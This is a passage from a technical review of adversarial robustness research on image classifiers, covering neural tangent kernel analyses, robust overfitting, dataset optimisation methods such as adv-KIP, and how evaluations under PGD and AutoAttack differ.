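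In both studies, the kernel changed most in the early epochs and adversarial training led to a different kernel from standard training, but the timing differed. Loo and colleagues found that both kinds of training brought the kernel close to its final state within about 30 epochs, and that the adversarial kernel took longer to settle when they raised the budget to 8/255. Tsilivis and Kempe used the same budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and saw the adversarial kernel settle much earlier than the standard one, so the difference may come from the architecture or the training settings.

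Their measures of concentration also seem to conflict. Loo and colleagues computed the effective rank, which is 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of images when all eigenvalues are the same:

erank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The effective rank was higher under adversarial training, meaning that the eigenvalues were more evenly spread, while Tsilivis and Kempe found more weight on the top 20 eigenvalues. These findings are compatible because both measures can rise together. A matrix with one eigenvalue of 10 and 25 eigenvalues of 1 has an effective rank of about 18, and its top 20 eigenvalues account for 95% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A matrix with 20 equal nonzero eigenvalues and no others has an effective rank of 20 and a share of 100%. Adversarial training could likewise spread weight more evenly among a moderate number of leading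 features while reducing the weight of the rest.

Loo and colleagues also found that attacks computed from the untrained network's kernel did not transfer to the trained network at all. The attack that Tsilivis and Kempe computed before training is therefore unlikely to work on a network such as ResNet-18, whose kernel changes too much during training.

### Why long adversarial training can lose robustness

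In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often rises, peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) proposed an explanation based on the NTK. Hou and colleagues cite a later version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2025.

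A hard limit on the perturbation is difficult to handle in continuous time. Fu and Wang replaced it with an attack that follows the loss gradient for a fixed time S, at a rate ηᵢ(t) that sets its strength for training image i. With squared loss, the average prediction of an infinitely wide network is then

fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ( I − exp(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t)) ) Y

This is the formula for standard training with the training time replaced by a diagonal matrix Ξ(t), whose entry for image i is

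Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp( Θₓ(xᵢ, xᵢ) ηᵢ(τ) S ) dτ

Here Θₓ is a second kernel, built from gradients with respect to the input instead of the weights. Without an attack, every ηᵢ is zero and every entry of Ξ equals t. The more strongly an attack perturbs an image, the longer that image's effective training time. Suppose two training images have a kernel value of 0 with each other and 1 with themselves, and the attack triples the effective training time of the second. At t = 1, the remaining errors are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. By t = 10, both errors are practically zero, so the attack no longer makes a noticeable difference.

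In general, too, the exponential term vanishes as training time t grows, and the prediction converges to the one that standard training would have reached. Stopping early preserves the effect of the attack, which fits the observation that early stopping reduces robust overfitting.

The argument requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and perturbations small enough to keep a certain matrix positive definite. Fu and Wang compute the attack on the linear model from the network's initial gradients, so the attack's direction does not adapt during training. They prove that the wide network and the linear model agree over any fixed period of training, but the linear model loses robustness as training time goes to infinity.

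To test the theory, Fu and Wang developed Adv-NTK, an algorithm that adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ directly. It built the kernel from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used PGD attacks on another 2,000 to choose the entries. For a five-layer fully connected architecture and a budget of 8/255, Adv-NTK reached 21.90% robust accuracy, compared with 4.74% for the plain kernel and 21.05% for a finite network of the same depth at the end of adversarial training. Comparisons with deeper networks are less informative, because those with eight or ten layers ended at 10% at this budget, no better than guessing. Adv-NTK did not match the best robust accuracy that finite networks reached during training. Fu and Wang suspect that the nonlinearity of finite networks gives them additional robustness.

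These figures support the idea that the timing of learning affects robustness, but they don't show that ordinary networks lose robustness for this reason. The five-layer network kept a robust accuracy of 21.05%. If it had reverted to the result of standard training, its robust accuracy should have been close to the plain kernel's 4.74%. It may not have reverted because the kernel changes during training. In Fu and Wang's theory, adversarial training leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged, but in the networks measured by Tsilivis and Kempe and by Loo and colleagues, it produced a different kernel. Even training to convergence on that kernel would not generally give the standard solution. Hou and colleagues list extending their own theory to changing kernels as an open problem.

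Memorisation is another possible cause. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, study why adversarially trained networks do well on clean test images but much worse on attacked ones. According to Fu and Wang, an earlier version of the paper showed that a two-layer convolutional network gradually memorises random noise in its adversarial training images. They object that this result covers only shallow networks and does not explain why a network loses robustness it has already gained.

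### From the kernel to the training algorithm

Kempe and Tsilivis next asked how the choice of training algorithm affects robustness. When many classifiers fit the training data, an algorithm tends to favour some of them, which is called its implicit bias. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied this mainly in linear models, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula. They proved that, when a robust solution exists, adversarial training by gradient descent with very small steps approaches the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, instead favours a small sum of absolute weights, which often suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In one simulation with few training examples, the two methods generalised about equally well without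 attacks, but their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points. The choice of algorithm also mattered in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at a budget of 0.2. Sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, beat ordinary gradient descent by an average of 4.11 points and avoided robust overfitting, although both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. In convolutional networks, ordinary gradient descent did better. The theory does not yet extend to kernels, because Tsilivis and colleagues had no general way to compute the worst-case margin, the distance from a wrong answer under attack, when the prediction depends on a nonlinear feature map of the input.

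## Building robust training data and testing it with stronger attacks

Adversarial training makes networks robust by changing how they learn. In their 2022 workshop paper, Tsilivis and colleagues changed the training images instead. If this worked, one group could do the compute-intensive optimisation once and publish the dataset, and anyone could then train a robust network on it in the ordinary way.

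### Optimising a training set against an attack

Their algorithm, adv-KIP, uses the closed-form kernel prediction and runs as follows:

1. Draw a set of images X_S with labels Y_S from the original training data. These are the images and labels that the algorithm will change.
2. Draw another batch, X_T with labels Y_T, to stand in for test images.
3. Attack this batch with PGD, using kernel regression on X_S and Y_S as the classifier. Call the attacked images X̃_T.
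4. Move X_S and Y_S a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when robust accuracy on validation images no longer improves.

With squared error, the loss in step 4 is

L(X_S, Y_S) = ‖ Y_T − Θ(X̃_T, X_S) Θ(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ Y_S ‖₂

where Θ(X̃_T, X_S) has one row for each attacked image. The earlier example with two training points shows why moving a training image can help. The points (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) gave the prediction x₁ − 10x₂, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 changed the class of the first point. If the second training point moves to (0, 1), the prediction becomes x₁ − x₂. The attacked point (0.9, 0.1) then scores 0.8 instead of −0.1 and keeps its class. The original image at (0, 0.1) is still fragile, because it lies too close to the boundary for a change in the training data to protect it easily.

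Without the attack in step 3, the procedure is essentially Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), which Timothy Nguyen and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to compress a large training set into a small one. Tsilivis and colleagues tested KIP datasets as a baseline because compression might discard fragile details. On MNIST, training on a KIP dataset of 30,000 images gave 98.23% accuracy on clean images and 0% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the best of three dataset sizes gave only 2.50% under attack, so any robustness from adv-KIP must come from the attack inside the loop.

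The kernels themselves did much better with adv-KIP. On MNIST, a three-layer convolutional kernel with only 5,000 optimised images reached 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under ten-step PGD, up from almost no robustness. A seven-layer fully connected kernel with 30,000 images reached 97.21% clean and 50.34% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best fully connected kernel reached 60.14% clean and 36.30% robust accuracy in the revised paper of January 2023, up from 59.95% and 21.56% in the first version of July 2022. All these tests attacked the original test images. At least against PGD, changing the data seemed to produce an accurate and robust MNIST classifier, which selecting the most robust features of a standard kernel had not done.

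### Networks trained on the optimised images

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the datasets, without adversarial examples or data augmentation. They used a convolutional network (CNN) with three convolutional layers and two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG11. The CIFAR-10 images were optimised with a three-layer fully connected kernel, which involves no convolution. The table compares these networks with adversarially trained ones at a budget of 8/255.

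| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Standard, on adv-KIP data | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Simple CNN | Adversarial, on original data | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | Standard, on adv-KIP data | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial, on original data | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | Standard, on adv-KIP data | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
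| VGG11 | Adversarial, on original data | 69.65% | 24.68% | 23.85% |

Training on the optimised data gave much higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training when robustness was measured with PGD, but adversarial training was more robust under AutoAttack. The same happened on MNIST, where the simple CNN trained on the optimised data had about 97% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.77% under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

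The adversarially trained networks in the table are small and were trained without data augmentation, so they are a baseline only for this experiment. Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench reported a best AutoAttack score of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget, nearly three times the simple CNN's 26.18%.

### Why PGD missed the adversarial examples

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so the overall score does not show which attack succeeded. In the revised paper, Tsilivis and colleagues ran the four attacks separately. They also added ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network.

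| Network trained on adv-KIP data | Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | Adaptive PGD, rescaling-proof loss | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 66.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| AlexNet | 44.55% | 1.44% | 7.42% | 5.41% |
| VGG11 | 48.81% | 0.63% | 6.33% | 9.06% |
| ResNet20 | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

For the simple CNN, replacing the loss function in an otherwise similar attack lowered accuracy from 66.33% to zero. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was almost as effective. Adversarial examples therefore existed around nearly every image, but the cross-entropy gradient did not lead to them. Researchers had previously seen this pattern, known as obfuscated gradients, in defences that added randomness or non-differentiable steps to the classifier, but here a change to the training data alone produced it.

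Overconfidence probably makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, a mechanism Croce and Hein described. With two classes, the gradient for a correctly classified image contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵘ), where u is the network's score for the correct class. This factor is about 0.05 at u = 3 and about 0.000000002 at u = 20, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds the network's confidence to 1.

Measurements during training fit this account. Both the loss and the size of the gradient shrank towards zero on correctly classified test images but grew on misclassified ones. The networks were also poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. Robust accuracy under PGD began to rise only after clean accuracy had almost stopped improving. Tsilivis and colleagues suggested that this delay occurs because adv-KIP optimises for the end of training. Growing overconfidence would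 produce the same delay, since a network's confidence can keep rising after its accuracy stops improving.

The optimisation may encourage this behaviour because step 4 rewards any change to the data that makes the attack in step 3 fail, even if it only hides the gradient and leaves the adversarial examples in place. In a CIFAR-10 run with ten PGD steps, the average gradient of the kernel classifier did shrink as adv-KIP proceeded.

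The illusion of robustness under PGD did not extend to ResNet20. It had the highest clean accuracy of the four networks, 81.53%, but its accuracy fell to 0.36% against the cross-entropy attack.

The first version of the paper reported the failure under AutoAttack, and its abstract called the robustness "somewhat fallacious". It still described the approach as very promising and suggested penalising small gradients, using other attacks inside the loop, and combining clean and robust losses. The revision tested two of these ideas. One replaced cross-entropy in step 3 with a version of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, which is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The simple CNN then scored 64.88% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The other used TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack, and the CNN scored 58.03% and 0.00%. Under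 AutoAttack, VGG11 reached 2.11% with DLR and 3.58% with TRADES, but these figures varied by several points between runs.

The DLR repair failed, which suggests that the loss used in the loop is not the only source of the problem. That loss can expose overconfidence in the kernel classifier, but adv-KIP cannot control how confident a network becomes after later training on the finished images.

### Retesting the Robust Features Dataset

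adv-KIP might simply have been a poor way to build robust data. To check, Tsilivis and colleagues retested the Robust Features Dataset, the best-known earlier attempt. Ilyas and colleagues had built it by taking an adversarially trained network and treating the activations of its last hidden layer, g(x), as its features. For each training image x, they started from another training image chosen at random and changed its pixels to solve

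minimise over x_r: ‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖₂

Ilyas and colleagues gave the result x_r the label of x. The robust network represents x_r and x almost identically, so the features it uses still predict the label. Other features should keep roughly their values from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. This assumes that changing the pixels to match one set of features leaves the rest alone, and they had no way to enforce that.

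They measured perturbations by their Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. A ResNet-50 with standard training on the new images had 48.20% robust accuracy at a length of 0.25 and 21.85% at 0.5. Standard training on the original images gave 4.49% and 0% at the same two lengths. The adversarially trained source network reached 82.48% and 70.90%. As a control, they built a dataset in the same way from a non-robust source network, and training on it gave only 0.82% at 0.25. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability is a property of the dataset as well as of the training method, and that filtering the data could make standard training significantly more robust.

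The retest began with a version of the dataset derived from a network trained against per-pixel attacks. At a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the simple CNN scored 52.91% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, the same pattern as with adv-KIP. But this budget allows much larger perturbations than the L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 in the original claim. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the larger of those budgets. The results for the public dataset at L2 budgets of 64/255 and 128/255, almost exactly 0.25 and 0.5, are a fairer comparison. The table compares them with the original figures and a later test by another group.

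| Test | Network | Attack | L2 budget of about 0.25 | L2 budget of about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | PGD | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Simple CNN | AutoAttack | 10.42% | 0.47% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | AlexNet | AutoAttack | 8.11% | 0.62% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | VGG11 | AutoAttack | 26.33% | 6.94% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ResNet20 | AutoAttack | 7.21% | 0.19% |
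| Independent test (2023) | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | not reported | 18.93% |

Some robustness therefore remained at the smaller budget, most of all in VGG11. The adv-KIP data also retained some robustness at 64/255, with 31.41% for VGG11 and 19.27% for AlexNet, but only 0.69% for ResNet20.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the independent test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They rebuilt the dataset and objected that the 2022 retest had used no data augmentation, a standard part of training on CIFAR-10. In their own experiments, using random flips and crops instead of no augmentation raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.24% to 19.49% at an L2 budget of 0.5, and from 4.27% to 12.37% at a per-pixel budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy rose by only about four points.

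This makes the original claim look better than the 2022 retest alone suggests. Accuracy of about 19% under AutoAttack is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported at the same budget under PGD, although the networks and the rebuilt data differ. The 2019 study also tried a second attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares the network's raw outputs and so avoids the main weakness of cross-entropy. That attack did not reduce accuracy any further than PGD did.

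The gap between attacks was also much smaller in the 2023 test. At 4/255, Li and colleagues measured 14.35% accuracy under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a difference of two points. In the 2022 retest, at 8/255, the simple CNN's accuracy was more than 50 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Training differences may explain part of this. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 epochs and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, which would favour networks whose gradients make PGD less effective. The 2023 networks trained for 50 epochs with augmentation and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce overconfidence.

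Li and colleagues still concluded that robust data are not enough on their own and need to be combined with changes to the model or its training, because even the better figures fall far short of the adversarially trained source network's. They also tried the data with methods that learn without labels, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. A linear classifier trained on top of the contrastive network reached 0.23% robust accuracy at 4/255.

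### Later attempts with much smaller datasets

Later work has mostly combined robustness with dataset distillation, the original purpose of KIP, in which a few synthetic images replace a large training set. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a small dataset that made it unnecessary would save that computation as well as the computation saved by training on fewer images.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, replaced the kernel with a record of real adversarial training. They trained a network adversarially on the full data and saved its weights after each epoch. They then started a second network from one of these checkpoints, θₜ, trained it for N steps on the synthetic images, and adjusted the images to reduce

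L = ‖ θ̂ₜ₊ₙ − θₜ₊ₘ ‖² / ‖ θₜ₊ₘ − θₜ ‖²

where θ̂ₜ₊ₙ stands for the weights after the N steps and θₜ₊ₘ for a checkpoint from M epochs later in adversarial training. Ordinary training on the images should thus lead to the weights that adversarial training had reached.

The direct version of this idea failed to improve robustness and reduced clean accuracy. Lai and colleagues found that the weights change too quickly during adversarial training for a few synthetic images to reproduce their path. They smoothed the path by replacing the weights at each point with a running average of current and earlier weights, and reported a significant gain in robustness. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison used ten-step PGD at 4/255. The adv-KIP results show that a good PGD score alone cannot establish robustness after this kind of data optimisation.

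A stronger evaluation appears in Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, presented at ICML. Their method, C2R, concentrates on the images that an attack brings closest to a wrong answer. For each image, it estimates the robust margin, the smallest lead that the correct class keeps over its strongest rival under any allowed perturbation:

m(x) = min over allowed δ of [ f_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) ]

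An image is robustly classified only if its margin, m(x), is positive. C2R handles the images with the smallest margins first and uses a contrastive loss that pulls each image towards its attacked version and away from other classes. A small convolutional network trained on 500 synthetic images, 50 per class, reached 64.73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 27.04% under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. That budget is a quarter of the one Tsilivis and colleagues used.

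The paper's appendix adds tests with larger attack budgets and AutoAttack. The table compares C2R with D4M at 50 images per class. D4M is a general distillation method that uses a diffusion model to generate typical images of each class.

| Budget | C2R, PGD | C2R, AutoAttack | D4M, PGD | D4M, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 27.04% | 22.49% | 23.08% | 21.77% |
| 4/255 | 4.93% | 3.56% | 3.84% | 3.50% |
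| 8/255 | 2.58% | not reported | 0.06% | not reported |

These results partly address the objection that the adv-KIP experiments raised. C2R loses less than five points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, so its PGD scores do not depend on severely obfuscated gradients. But at 8/255, where adv-KIP failed, PGD alone reduces accuracy to 2.58%, and AutoAttack would be unlikely to leave more. C2R's advantage over D4M also shrinks under AutoAttack, from 3.96 points to 0.72 at 2/255 and to 0.06 at 4/255. At 1/255, D4M does better, with 43.00% against 40.67%. It is somewhat unclear which version of AutoAttack was used, because Li and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on an adaptive variant instead of Croce and Hein's original.

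Fewer images per class gave more robustness at the larger perturbation budgets. With one image per class, C2R kept 13.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, almost four times as much as with 50, but its clean accuracy was only 35.04%. Li and colleagues suggest that a denser synthetic set makes classes overlap more near the decision boundary, where attacks succeed most easily.

Their introduction also lists the adv-KIP paper among studies that together suggest robust dataset distillation is feasible. The adv-KIP results support this only for PGD. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the original adv-KIP data all averaged less than 1% accuracy.
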